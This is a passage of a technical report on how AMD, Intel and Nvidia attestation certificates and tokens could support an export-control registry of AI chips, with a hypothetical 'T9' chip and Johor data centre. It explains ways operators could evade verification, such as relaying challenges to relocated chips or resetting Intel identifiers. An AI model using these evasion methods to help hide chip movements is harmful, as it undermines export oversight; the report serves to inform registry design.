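Certificates for servers with several processors also contain a 16-byte Platform Instance ID and three flags.

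Unlike the PPID, the FMSPC identifies a type of processor or platform, so a great many servers have the same one. The FMSPC of a customised version might hint at the buyer if Intel made that version for only one company, but Intel would have to confirm this.

Version 1.4 of the specification allows two SGX types, standard and scalable. Code from Fortanix, a company that makes confidential computing software, refers to version 1.5 and includes a third type, "scalable with integrity". According to comments in the code, the scalable type keeps enclave memory confidential, and the newer type also protects it against tampering. A program written for version 1.4 might reject a newer server because its SGX type isn't one of the original two.

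With so many version numbers, a reader can't always tell which of two servers has the newer software. Fortanix's code compares seventeen numbers, one for each of the sixteen components plus the PCESVN. If server A has 5 and 3 for two components and server B has 4 and 4, the code treats neither as newer. A rule such as "version 4 or higher" therefore has to set a minimum for each component. The same applies to the four or five numbers in an AMD certificate.

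A PCK also changes with the security versions, as a VCEK does. One server can have a certificate for each security level Intel has defined for it, all with the same PPID. On servers with several processors, the start-up firmware may select a lower security version than the one installed, but never a higher one, so here too a signature establishes the minimum version installed.

### One processor or a whole server

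In a server with a single processor, the PPID identifies that processor. Multiple processors in the same server share one PPID, which identifies the combination. Intel calls a physical processor a "package" and the combination a "platform instance".

The issuer's name on an Intel certificate shows whether the platform has one processor or several. The Processor Certificate Authority (CA) signs certificates for single-processor platforms, and the Platform CA signs those for multi-processor ones. The certificate has no field for the number of processors, so a Platform CA certificate could belong to a server with two processors or eight.

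A single processor's keys come from a secret inside the chip, but a multi-processor server creates its keys after assembly. Intel's guide to these servers describes the process:

1. When the server first starts, the processors generate a set of random keys to share.
2. Each processor encrypts a copy with its own hardware key, and the start-up firmware saves the encrypted copies in the server's flash memory.
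3. The processors produce a platform manifest, which contains information about every processor and a signature from each.
4. Software on the server sends the manifest to Intel's registration service, which checks the signatures against its database of processor certificates.
5. If every processor is genuine and compatible with the others, Intel records the platform and can issue PCK certificates for it.

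If a server fails registration, or its operator never sends the manifest, the server still works and SGX stays on, but it can't prove anything to an outside verifier. A count of PCK certificates would leave out these servers.

### When the identifiers change

The identifiers of a multi-processor server are tied to its shared keys, so they can change while the processors stay the same. The server's settings menu may offer an SGX factory reset, which deletes the saved keys. At the next start, the processors generate new keys, and the server must register again as a new platform instance with a new PPID and Platform Instance ID. Intel says the reset is useful when an owner recycles a server.

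This is a serious weakness for a registry. Suppose the data-centre company in Johor registers 100 two-processor servers by PPID and then resets 40 of them. If it registers those 40 again, the list will show 140 servers. If it sells them instead, their new PPIDs will match nothing on the list, and the 40 old entries will look like servers that have stopped responding.

The identifier can also stay the same while the processors change. When an operator adds or replaces a processor, Intel's service checks that the new one is genuine, and the server then gives it the existing keys. An operator could replace one processor in January and the other in June, and the server would keep its PPID even though both original processors were gone. Removing a processor or moving it to another socket doesn't change the keys either.

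Of the three flags in a multi-processor certificate, Dynamic Platform is the most useful for spotting this, because it shows whether the platform can accept additional processors. If it is false, nobody can add a processor under the old identity, although someone could still remove one. SMT Enabled shows whether each core can run more than one thread at a time, which matters for security but not for tracing hardware.

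The Cached Keys flag shows whether Intel stores the platform's root keys. Intel stores them if the operator registers the server directly with the registration service. If the operator instead first sends the manifest as part of a certificate request, Intel computes the public key it needs and immediately discards the root keys, though it still keeps standard data about the platform. An operator can choose this second route to prevent Intel from storing the keys, but must then send a manifest with later certificate requests.

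The PCK certificate doesn't include a better identifier for the physical processors, the 16-byte Provisioning Registration ID (PRID). Each processor for multi-processor servers has its own PRID, which Intel uses during registration. Intel's service has to recognise every processor in a manifest, so Intel could in principle tell that a "new" platform contains two processors it has seen before. A registry for these servers would need to get the PRIDs from Intel or the operator, or have an inspector read the numbers printed on the processors.

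AMD's hwID avoids most of these problems because it belongs to one chip. The firmware specification provides no command for changing it. An operator can hide the hwID in a report, but two reports that show different hwIDs come from different processors.

### Why Intel encrypts the PPID

A PPID stays the same through every firmware update, and on a single-processor server it is permanent. Any program that could read it could later recognise the machine. Two tenants who rented the same server a month apart could find out that they had shared it, and an outsider could follow one machine from customer to customer. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* explains that the platform's owner, rather than Intel, can control which enclaves obtain the PPID, partly to prevent its abuse where privacy matters.

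Even an authorised enclave gets the PPID only in encrypted form. The guide *dcap attestation framework*, from the confidential computing company enclaive, explains that the requesting enclave supplies a public key, which Intel's software uses to encrypt the PPID. Where privacy is important, that key can belong to the certificate service, so that nobody in between can read the PPID. Intel's certificate service accepts a PPID only as a 384-byte encrypted value.

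A registry should not store this 384-byte value as the chip identifier. The encryption adds random data each time, so encrypting the same PPID twice gives different results. One server could appear under a new identifier every time somebody checked it.

The 16-byte PPID appears unencrypted in the PCK certificate. Intel's registration service also returns it unencrypted when an operator registers a multi-processor server. Encryption protects the PPID from other software on the machine and from anyone who intercepts the request, but an auditor who has the certificate can read it.

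The auditor should check that the 16-byte value is the PPID, because Intel's tools also use another 16-byte value, QE_ID, to look up certificates. Intel notes that software generates the QE_ID and that it is not a hardware identifier. Fortanix's code names its certificate files after the QE_ID, so someone who copied identifiers from the file names would fill a registry with the wrong numbers.

### The certificates side by side

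| | AMD VCEK | AMD VLEK | Intel PCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | One processor | One cloud provider | One processor, or a group of processors that share keys |
| Identifier | hwID: 64 bytes on Milan, Genoa and Siena; 8 bytes on Turin | csp_id: text from the provider's TLS certificate | PPID: 16 bytes; multi-processor servers also have a 16-byte Platform Instance ID |
| Can the operator change the identifier? | No | Only by using a TLS certificate with a different subject | Yes on multi-processor servers, with a factory reset |
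| Product | Product line and stepping | Product line and stepping | FMSPC (6 bytes) and SGX type |
| Security versions | Four, or five on Turin | Four | Sixteen components, PCESVN and CPUSVN; also the PCE-ID |
| Flags | None | None | Dynamic Platform, Cached Keys and SMT Enabled, on multi-processor servers only |
| Certificate serial number | Always 0 | Always 0 | Intel's number for the certificate |
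| Period of validity | From the day before issue to seven years after it | From the day before issue to seven years after it | About seven years |
| Address | AMD, Santa Clara | AMD, Santa Clara | Intel, Santa Clara |

None of these certificates lists the GPUs in the server, so a record of AI chips needs identifiers from the GPUs themselves. The record can use the CPU's identifier only to describe the server the GPUs were in at the last check.

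## Reading the certificates and reports of Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their own keys and certificates, separate from those of the CPUs in the same server. They supply three of the nine facts: the chip's identity, model and firmware state. The newest version of Nvidia's software can add some information about links to other chips. The details are harder to establish than for AMD and Intel, which publish the fields of their certificates. Much of what outsiders know about Nvidia's certificate chain comes from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who intercepted certificates and reports on an H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation.

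### The five certificates of an H100

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe a chain of five certificates, two more than AMD's. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a follow-up from 2026, describe the same five:

| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own | The GPU's driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | The starting point for trust in Nvidia |
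| Model | Root | The driver | Judging by the name, it covers a GPU model or family |
| Provisioner | Model | The driver | Its key signs the certificates of individual GPUs |
| Device identity | Provisioner | The GPU | Identifies one GPU |
| Attestation | Device identity | The GPU | Vouches for the key that signs reports |

The verifier uses its own root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, the software through which a server's operating system controls the GPU.

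Nvidia burns the device identity key into fuses in the chip during manufacturing. Each GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. A fingerprint of the device identity public key is therefore a good chip identifier for an H100, and it would remain correct even if Nvidia reissued the certificate with a new serial number. With AMD, by contrast, the key changes with security updates and the hwID stays the same.

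The attestation key is less suitable, because the two papers give different accounts of how the GPU makes it. In 2025 Gu and colleagues wrote that the GPU derives the key from measurements of security fuses that Nvidia sets at the factory. In 2026 they wrote that the GPU mixes its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware. If the first account is right, the key should stay the same for the life of the chip, but if the second is right, some firmware updates will change it, as in DICE.

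While checking the chain, the verifier also uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates. OCSP gives the status of one certificate at a time, so the verifier doesn't have to wait for the next revocation list. Each request identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number. If each device identity certificate has its own serial number, Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a single stolen GPU, which AMD can't do with an ordinary revocation list.

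Nvidia can also suspend a certificate. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference guide to verification results, a warning appears when a certificate is on hold, a status the issuer can later lift. A hold or revocation changes only an entry in Nvidia's records, so the GPU will keep computing for anyone who doesn't check the certificate's status.

These status requests could be useful to a registry if Nvidia keeps them, like the requests AMD receives for its cloud providers' keys. Nvidia would also have the network address each request came from, but that address belongs to the verifier, which may be in a different country from the GPU.

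### Evidence from a Blackwell GPU

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process as identical to Hopper's, using the same software and producing results with the same structure and content. The certificates themselves may still differ.

Several small processors inside a GPU share the work of starting it securely. On an H100, the device identity certificate belongs to the permanent start-up code of one of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP). Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's driver code and concluded that another of these processors, the Secure Processor (SEC2), can start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. They suggest that Nvidia is moving security functions into SEC2. A program written for the H100 might reject a genuine Blackwell GPU because it expects exactly five certificates or looks for one that belongs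 to the GSP. Anyone writing such a program should test it on both generations.

NVIDIA's *Getting Started* includes a sample of the raw evidence from a Blackwell GPU, with fields for the architecture, the nonce, the attestation report and the certificate chain. The report and the chain are in Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters that standard tools can decode.

The sample report begins with the characters EeAB, which decode to the hexadecimal bytes 11, E0 and 01. In SPDM, these mean version 1.1, a request for measurements, and a request for a signature, respectively. The evidence therefore contains the verifier's request as well as the GPU's reply, and a verifier needs both because the signature covers both. Signing is optional in SPDM, so an auditor who receives evidence from someone else should check the third byte.

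The architecture field is less trustworthy because it may simply repeat the command's input. In the sample, the person running the command specifies Blackwell, and the output contains BLACKWELL. An auditor should take the architecture from the signed report or the certificates instead.

### What the signed report adds

NVIDIA uses SPDM's standard measurement response as the GPU's attestation report. On an H100, the response has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a set of configuration data. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

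After checking the certificate chain, the report's signature and the nonce, the verifier works through the contents as follows:

1. It reads the driver and VBIOS identifiers.
2. It downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each from Nvidia. A manifest is a signed list of the hashes that Nvidia expects for that version.
3. It checks the signature on each manifest, using a separate certificate chain.
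4. It compares the hashes in the report with those in the manifests.

The verifier chooses manifests that match the firmware versions it finds. If a GPU has a two-year-old VBIOS with a known flaw, the verifier will fetch the two-year-old manifest, and the hashes will match. A match shows that the firmware is an unaltered copy of some Nvidia release. Unless Nvidia has revoked the old manifest's certificate, the verifier has to compare the version with its own minimum to find out whether the firmware is recent enough. VBIOS versions contain hexadecimal digits, as in Nvidia's example 96.00.9F.00.01, so software that expects decimal numbers may sort them incorrectly or fail to read them.

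The verifier also compares a firmware hash (FWID) in the certificate chain with the report. This should catch anyone who pairs a certificate made under one firmware version with a report made under another. Nvidia lists the result as true or false but doesn't specify which certificate holds the hash or which part of the report it has to match. The hash is probably in the attestation certificate, because Nvidia installs the device identity certificate at the factory and can't know what firmware the GPU will load years later.

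It is also unclear what some of the 64 records cover. The driver runs on the server's CPU, so it is odd for a GPU to measure it. On Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had read the verifier's source code asked *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* These measurements may cover the GSP's firmware, since Nvidia distributes it with the driver. In that case, a match would provide little information about the part of the driver that runs on the CPU.

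### A verification token, line by line

Most users never see the raw report. Nvidia's software checks it and produces a token listing the results, in the Entity Attestation Token format. The token has an overall part and a set of claims for each GPU or switch. The table covers version 3.0 of the token for a single GPU and omits the prefix "x-nvidia-" from the many claim names that have it. The driver and VBIOS versions are Nvidia's examples, and the other values are illustrative.

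| Claim | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall part** | | |
| ver | 3.0 | The version of the claims |
| iss | The verifier's name | Who issued the token |
| sub | A label | The subject of the claims |
| eat_nonce | 64 hexadecimal characters | The random number in the challenge |
| overall-att-result | true | Whether the attestation succeeded |
| submods | A fingerprint | Ties the GPU's claims to the overall part |
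| **Claims for the GPU** | | |
| hwmodel | A model name | The hardware model |
| ueid | A long identifier | The individual device |
| oemid | A number | The manufacturer |
| gpu-driver-version | 550.90.07 | The driver version |
| gpu-vbios-version | 96.00.9F.00.01 | The start-up firmware version |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on, so the GPU should load only signed firmware |
| dbgstat | disabled | Debugging facilities are off |
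| gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain | valid, with an expiry date | The state of the certificates, including any revocation |
| gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | true | The firmware hash in the certificate matches the report |
| Three claims about reading the report, its signature and its nonce | true | The report is readable, genuine and fresh |
| gpu-arch-check | true | The verifier recognises the architecture |
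| attestation-warning | Empty | Would contain a message if a certificate were on hold |
| measres | success | The measurements match the manifests |
| Thirteen claims about the two manifests | true or valid | The manifests are available, genuine and consistent |
| eat_nonce and iss | As above | The nonce and issuer again |
| gpu-switch-pdis | A list | Identifiers for connections to NVSwitches (optional) |

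None of the 37 claims covers the GPU's owner, the customer, the end use or the location, and no claim in versions 1.0 or 2.0 did either. Of the 37 claims, 21 concern the verifier's own checks.

A few claim names could mislead someone looking for those facts. Lundblade and colleagues define "oemid" as the manufacturer of the hardware, and NVIDIA describes it as an identifier for the maker of the firmware. The name could suggest the server's seller, because an OEM in the computer trade is usually a company such as Dell that builds servers from other companies' chips. The "sub" claim doesn't identify the customer, and "iss" identifies whoever checked the GPU, who may have no other connection with it.

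The issuer also matters because Nvidia's software can verify a report locally or send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. If the data-centre company in Johor verifies its own GPUs locally and emails the tokens to an export official, the official has to trust the company to have run the verification software honestly. The official should ask for the raw evidence, made with a nonce that the official chose, or for a token from a verifier that the company doesn't control.

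For a machine with Intel's TDX and an Nvidia GPU, an Intel service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and places Nvidia's token inside its own. But the two pieces of evidence are independent, and Intel allows the GPU to be in a remote server, so the combined token is weak evidence that the CPU and GPU were in the same machine.

### Which identifier to store

The ueid is the obvious identifier for a registry to use, because in the standard it is in effect a device's serial number. But NVIDIA describes it only as a "Universal Entity Id" and doesn't state where its software gets the value. If the value is a certificate's serial number, the same GPU would get a new ueid when that certificate was reissued. The problem would be worse if the GPU remakes that certificate after firmware updates, because the ueid could then change after each update.

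A registry's designers could test this on a few GPUs by decoding the certificate chain from the raw evidence and comparing the ueid with each certificate's serial number. They could then update the firmware, move the GPU to another server and repeat the check. Until they know the answer, they should store the fingerprint of the device identity key alongside the ueid.

It is similarly unclear how specific hwmodel is, since Nvidia gives no example value. Export rules differ for chips within the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If hwmodel identified only the underlying chip design, an official could not use it to determine which rules apply, and the registry would have to take the product name from the sales record.

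The token also has no claim for the serial number or part number of the board that holds the GPU. An invoice or customs form is likely to list those numbers rather than a ueid. Somebody therefore has to record which board number belongs to which chip, which would be easiest for Nvidia to do in the factory.

Software that reads tokens must also handle changes between versions. Version 1.0 had a claim for the GPU's UUID, an identifier that administrators often use. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit it, so records that used UUIDs from old tokens could not be matched to new tokens by UUID. The term for a successful comparison has changed too, from "comparison-successful" in one part of version 1.0 to "success".

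### Connections to NVSwitches

An NVSwitch is an Nvidia chip that connects GPUs to each other at high speed within a server or rack. In version 3.0, a GPU's claims can include a list of "PDIs" for its connections to NVSwitches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has matching entries for the switch's own PDI and a list of PDIs for the GPUs.

Nvidia expands the abbreviation PDI in two ways. Both guides to the claims expand it as "physical data interface", which would mean that each value identifies a connection. But NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_pdi*, the documentation for a function that looks up a GPU's PDI, expands it as "Per Device Identifier". "Per Device Identifier" seems more likely, because a switch has many connections but reports only one PDI for itself. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* gives the length of a PDI as 64 bits.

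If that reading is right, the lists show which GPUs share a server or rack. Suppose a server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, and each GPU reports the same four PDIs. If one of the GPUs reports four different PDIs at an audit six months later, someone has probably moved it to another server. The CPU's identifier would not show this.

The claims are optional, so a token may not contain them. A GPU's claims also leave out its own PDI, so to match the GPU with an entry in a switch's list, the auditor would have to look up the PDI through the driver, which the operator controls.

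The November 2026 remote-access rule adds up computing power across linked data centres. The more serious limit for this rule is that the tokens would not show those links, because they run over ordinary networks rather than NVSwitches. Two sites that work as one would therefore look unconnected.

### Certificates that identify a factory or a tray

In Nvidia's largest systems, a whole rack works as one machine, with the GPUs in some trays and the NVSwitches in others. The switch trays have certificates that come close to giving two of the missing facts, a chip's location and the server it belongs to.

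The first belongs to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and signs measurements of the tray's start-up software. Nvidia describes four levels of keys for it. The root key signs the certificate of an intermediate authority at Nvidia's headquarters, which signs the certificate of a "provisioning facility" authority. The facility's key certifies the TPM's own attestation key. Each manufacturing facility has several of these authorities, so anyone with a list of which authority belongs to which site could trace a certificate to a particular factory.

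A certificate can indicate the factory where Nvidia or its contractor installed the key, which could be useful to an investigator. If a seller says that a tray came from one factory and its certificate indicates another, the investigator has a reason to ask questions. But the certificate doesn't show where the tray went after that. It stays the same when the tray moves, and two trays from the same factory will have the same kind of certificate even if one goes to Texas and the other to Johor.

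The H100's provisioner certificate is in the same position in its chain, just above the individual device. It may also differ from factory to factory, but neither paper on the H100 shows that it does.

The second near miss is a newer kind of certificate for the trays in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia publishes a "Platform Identity" root, an authority below it for "VR NVL Switch Tray Identity", and four authorities below that whose numbers range from 01 to 17. Judging by these names, the certificates at the bottom identify a tray rather than a chip.

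A tray is a convenient unit for an inventory because an inspector can see and count it. But as with Intel's multi-processor servers, its contents can change while its identity stays the same. Nvidia's list covers only the certificate authorities, so it doesn't show whether a tray's own certificate names the chips inside. If the certificate doesn't name them, an operator could replace an NVSwitch without any visible change. Switch trays also contain no GPUs, so even a perfect record of them would not count the chips that matter most for export rules.

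The older GB200 switch trays have finer-grained identities. NVIDIA lists separate signers for the tray's management controller, its CPU, a programmable chip and each of its two NVSwitches. Most of these signers are external roots of trust, small security chips that sit beside the component and attest to its firmware. Strictly speaking, such a certificate identifies the security chip, not the NVSwitch next to it.

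An auditor with an account on the management controller can use it to collect the external roots of trust's signed measurements over the network. The controller doesn't provide the TPM's measurements, so the auditor has to request those from the tray's operating system. The auditor can also get the roots of trust's measurements from that system's command line, where the nonce is optional. The controller generates a nonce if the auditor leaves it out, but an outside auditor should always supply one.

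### When a GPU will answer a challenge

Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, and that is still the documented way to use it on Hopper GPUs. Nvidia requires the GPU to be connected to a confidential virtual machine, which needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The virtual machine must run one of two versions of the Ubuntu operating system.

This makes a surprise audit of ordinary H100s difficult. About 760 H100s reach the remote-access rule's threshold, and they would fill 95 servers with eight GPUs each. If the GPUs were running in normal mode, the operator would have to stop the customers' work, switch on confidential computing, reset the GPUs and start a confidential virtual machine on every server. On the eight-GPU server that Gu and colleagues tested, a virtual machine could use only one GPU in this mode.

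Blackwell GPUs are easier to check. Nvidia's Corelib library, which was designed for Blackwell and tested on it, collects evidence from a GPU outside confidential-computing mode by communicating directly with its firmware. Nvidia's current verification software also offers "general" attestation without confidential computing on any "supported" GPU, but the page describing it doesn't list the supported models, so they may not include an H100 in normal mode.

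According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a guide to installing an agent that monitors fleets of GPUs, the agent's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. The attestation code, documented in pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), runs at intervals that the operator can configure. For each GPU, it collects the architecture, certificate chain, driver and VBIOS versions, report, nonce and a version number. A regulator could get a much more current inventory from such an agent than from a yearly audit, but would still need other sources for the owner, customer and address.

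All these methods require the operator's cooperation. Nvidia's sample command for collecting evidence needs administrator rights on the server, so an outsider can't challenge a GPU unless the operator runs the software or gives the outsider access.

A failed attestation check doesn't by itself stop a GPU from working. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU won't accept work until it is set to a "ready" state, but the verifier doesn't do this automatically. That step is left to the user or the software that manages the data centre, based on the verifier's result. In normal mode, the GPU accepts work without this step. A rule that GPUs must pass attestation before they work would therefore have to be enforced by the operator's software or by new firmware from Nvidia.

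### What Nvidia has not documented

Nvidia has given different accounts of which part of the GPU signs the report. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 signs it, and only SEC2 can access the device identity key. In a 2023 conference talk, Nvidia's engineers said that a different processor, the Foundation Security Processor, signs it. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant to users, because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway.

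That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to rent an H100, but less satisfactory for someone who maintains a registry. If a researcher found a way to read SEC2's memory, the registry's staff would need to know immediately whether the identity keys were at risk, and only Nvidia could tell them. They would also want to know how Nvidia updates SEC2's firmware, which Gu and colleagues could not determine.

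A GPU has control registers, small storage locations through which software reads and changes its settings. Confidential-computing mode is supposed to hide most of them from the server's operator. The researchers tested this on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte address range for these registers, four bytes at a time. In confidential-computing mode, 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million locations still returned a value other than zero or an error code. Nvidia publishes no description of what most registers do, and the researchers have asked it to explain why these remain visible.

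Some of Nvidia's public documentation is also out of date. The guide to GPU claims still defines a successful architecture check as "AMPERE or HOPPER", although Nvidia supports the same claims on Blackwell. A verifier written from that definition alone would reject every Blackwell GPU.

Nvidia documents its network hardware better than its GPUs. The index page of NVIDIA Device Identity Services offers root certificates for two families of network devices, BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7, but none for GPUs. For the newer ConnectX-8 network card, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the device keeps three certificates in its software image, one in write-protected memory and the rest in temporary memory that it refills at each start. It also mentions spare slots for customers' own certificate chains. Nvidia could answer most of the questions about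 ueid, hwmodel and the firmware hash, without exposing any secret keys, by publishing a similar page for each GPU model with one real certificate chain and a note on the source of each claim.

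## What a valid certificate proves and the mistaken conclusions drawn from it

When every check on a T9 passes, the verifier knows that someone with access to a private key has just signed a message, and that Tarn assigned that key to one specific T9. If nobody has copied the key, that T9 signed the message, and the verifier has good reason to believe the firmware versions in it. Real certificates from AMD, Intel and Nvidia support about the same conclusion, which covers only a few of the nine facts that export rules depend on.

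### The three makers side by side

The table counts a fact as stated if it appears in the certificate or in the signed report or token that goes with it.

| Fact | AMD | Intel | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Stated | Stated for single-processor servers; partly stated for others, where one identifier covers a group | Stated |
| Model | Partly stated: product line and stepping | Partly stated: type of processor or platform | Partly stated: apparently the chip design, not the product |
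| Firmware state | Stated: current security versions | Partly stated: minimum security versions | Stated: driver and VBIOS versions, with hashes |
| Owner | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Operator | Partly stated: a cloud provider's name, only with a VLEK | Absent | Absent |
| End user | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| End use | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Location | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Links to other chips | Absent | Partly stated: whether the server has one processor or several | Partly stated: an optional list of NVSwitch connections |

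The entry for Nvidia's model is based on a sample token in Intel's (2026) guide to checking Nvidia GPUs together with Intel processors. The token shows two Blackwell GPUs, both with the hwmodel "GB100". The guide lists the B100 and B200 as the supported products, so hwmodel doesn't seem to identify the specific product.

The end-use row is correct even though AMD and Intel reports contain a fingerprint of the software that a virtual machine started with. A customer can start the same software to recommend shoes or to train a language model, and the fingerprint would be identical.

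### What the maker knows when it signs

An issuer can vouch only for what it knows when it signs. Nvidia installs a GPU's device identity certificate at the factory, perhaps before the GPU has a buyer, and certainly before anyone has rented it.

AMD makes a VCEK certificate whenever somebody requests one, which can be years after the sale, but it still couldn't reliably add the current owner's name. The requester may be the owner, a tenant or a stranger with a copy of the chip identifier, and AMD can't tell which from the request.

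The VLEK is an exception. AMD can put a cloud provider's name in that certificate because the provider has registered with AMD and identifies itself when it requests the key. However, in *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) finds it difficult to interpret AMD's documentation as offering the VLEK to organisations other than cloud providers.

Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe the same gap in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. They explain that evidence from an Intel server doesn't by itself identify who controls the server, so a customer can't use it to check that the machine belongs to the cloud provider that claims to be hosting the customer's work. The engineers propose that owners, cloud providers or fleet managers sign a separate statement of who controls the server. Location also has to be certified by someone who knows it, and *Narrowing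 the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests combining a third party that certifies where a machine is with sensors that detect intruders.

Even if an issuer knows a chip's owner, tenant and address, these can change after it issues the certificate. The Blackwell certificate chain in Intel's sample expires at the end of 9999, so a buyer's name in it could outlast the company. A certificate that expired every month would limit the error to a month, but someone would have to confirm the facts at each renewal. Most of the work would then be keeping the record up to date, with the certificate used only to deliver it.

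### A valid answer from a chip somewhere else

Suppose the data-centre company in Johor secretly moves its 1,000 T9s to Shenzhen and leaves the empty servers running. An export official has a list of the chips' identifiers and challenges the servers over the network.

1. The first server in Johor receives the official's nonce and forwards it to a T9 in Shenzhen.
2. The T9 puts the nonce in a report and signs it.
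3. The server in Johor sends the report back to the official.

The signature is valid, the nonce is correct and the identifier is on the list, even though the answer was relayed from another place. The official could repeat the check 1,000 times and get a different, genuine answer each time. The nonce shows that each answer is new, but not which building it came from. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about server processors in *Proof of Cloud*. They find that a verifier who can contact a machine only over a network can't tell from standard attestation that the answer came from somewhere else.

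A secure connection to the server in Johor wouldn't help. It would show that the official was talking to the company's server, and the report would show that a genuine T9 had answered, but the two could be different machines. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes this problem for ordinary cloud customers. An attacker can read a customer's request and pass it on to the genuine service, which returns the expected result, so the customer sees nothing wrong.

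Checking the chip identifier stops some relays. Sakurai considers an attacker who runs a customer's work on a machine at home and claims that the machine is in a well-guarded data centre. The claim fails because the attacker's chip isn't on the list of chips that the data centre's owner has signed. But the check would not alert export officials to a chip responding from Shenzhen, because it is the chip they expect and its identifier will match.

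Other defences check that two pieces of evidence come from the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs each derive a secret key from the processor they run on. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another genuine machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. But the check still passes if the Johor company moves the whole server to Shenzhen, because both programs still run on the same processor.

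Rezabek and colleagues tie the processor's report to a second report from a TPM, a separate security chip whose certificate the cloud provider issued. They assume that a provider won't tamper with its own machines because it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. A hospital that rents from a large provider can reasonably accept that assumption, but an export official can't if the provider may itself have moved the chips.

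A remote inspector can time the chip's answer to a challenge to put an upper limit on how far away the chip is. An inspector in the building can more simply disconnect the server from its network and send the challenge through a cable.

### The number on the label

A customs officer who opens a crate of GPU boards can't send them a cryptographic challenge, because the boards are unpowered. The officer can compare the serial numbers on the labels with the invoice. But a registry that lists only chip identifiers wouldn't help, because a chip's identifier needn't match anything on the label or the invoice.

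Nobody can calculate one number from the other, either. For example, AMD's newest processors have random identifiers. Somebody therefore has to record which label belongs to which chip.

The maker can do this most easily, while testing each board before it ships. A buyer who does it on delivery must read each label by hand and work out which board is answering, which isn't obvious in a server with eight of them. If a worker mixes up two boards, both identifiers are still genuine, so no signature check will reveal the mistake. It may go unnoticed until someone steals one of the boards and the police search for the wrong one.

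Repairs can also separate the two numbers. A T9's key is inside the chip, so if a workshop moves the chip to a new board, the identifier moves with it but the label stays on the old board. If Tarn replaces a faulty board under warranty, both numbers change. Unless somebody records the exchange, the old T9 will look missing and the new one will look unlicensed.

*Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's user forum, announces a new tool that makes it easier to collect the electronic identifiers of Intel servers. The tool extracts Platform Instance IDs from certificates and processor registration IDs from platform manifests. Matching those IDs to the labels is still a separate task.

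### A GPU's certificate and the server around it

A GPU's certificate contains nothing about the CPU that controls it. If the Johor company moves eight GPUs from one server to another, the certificates of the GPUs and of both servers' CPUs stay the same.

Combined attestation seems to fill this gap, because it produces one token that covers both kinds of chip. For an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, Intel's guide describes the process as follows:

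1. Software in a confidential virtual machine gets a signed report about that virtual machine, using the CPU's keys.
2. It gets a separate report and certificate chain for the GPU from Nvidia's driver.
3. It sends both to Intel's verification service, which checks the CPU's evidence and has Nvidia check the GPU's.
4. Intel checks the certificate behind the token that Nvidia returns, and puts the two sets of results in separate sections of a larger token.

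Intel's signature on the larger token shows that both pieces of evidence arrived in the same request and passed, but not that the chips were in the same server. Intel requires only that Nvidia's driver run on whichever server the GPU is in.

The same caution applies when one token covers several GPUs. A request can cover up to eight, and both GPUs in the sample signed the same nonce. This shows that they answered the same challenge, but they could have been in different buildings.

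The CPU and the GPU are linked, although neither certificate records the link. Before they exchange confidential data, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys for an encrypted channel, so software in the virtual machine could report which GPU was at the other end. A verifier would have to examine that software and then check its fingerprint in the CPU's report to make sure the operator hadn't replaced it. Even then, the verifier would learn which GPU the virtual machine was using, but not how far away that GPU was.

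### When a chip doesn't answer

If a T9 fails to answer a challenge, someone may have stolen it or smuggled it abroad and sold it. It may also be switched off, broken or in storage until a new power supply arrives.

Some innocent causes have nothing to do with the chip. If Nvidia's verification service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error and issues no token. A long delay can also make the nonce expire before the verifier finishes. Intel recommends retrying, and offers a local verifier that depends less on Nvidia's service but still needs Nvidia for lists of expected firmware hashes and certificate status. In one version of Intel's client software, a single GPU of an unsupported type causes an error, so one old card could make seven modern GPUs in the same server look missing.

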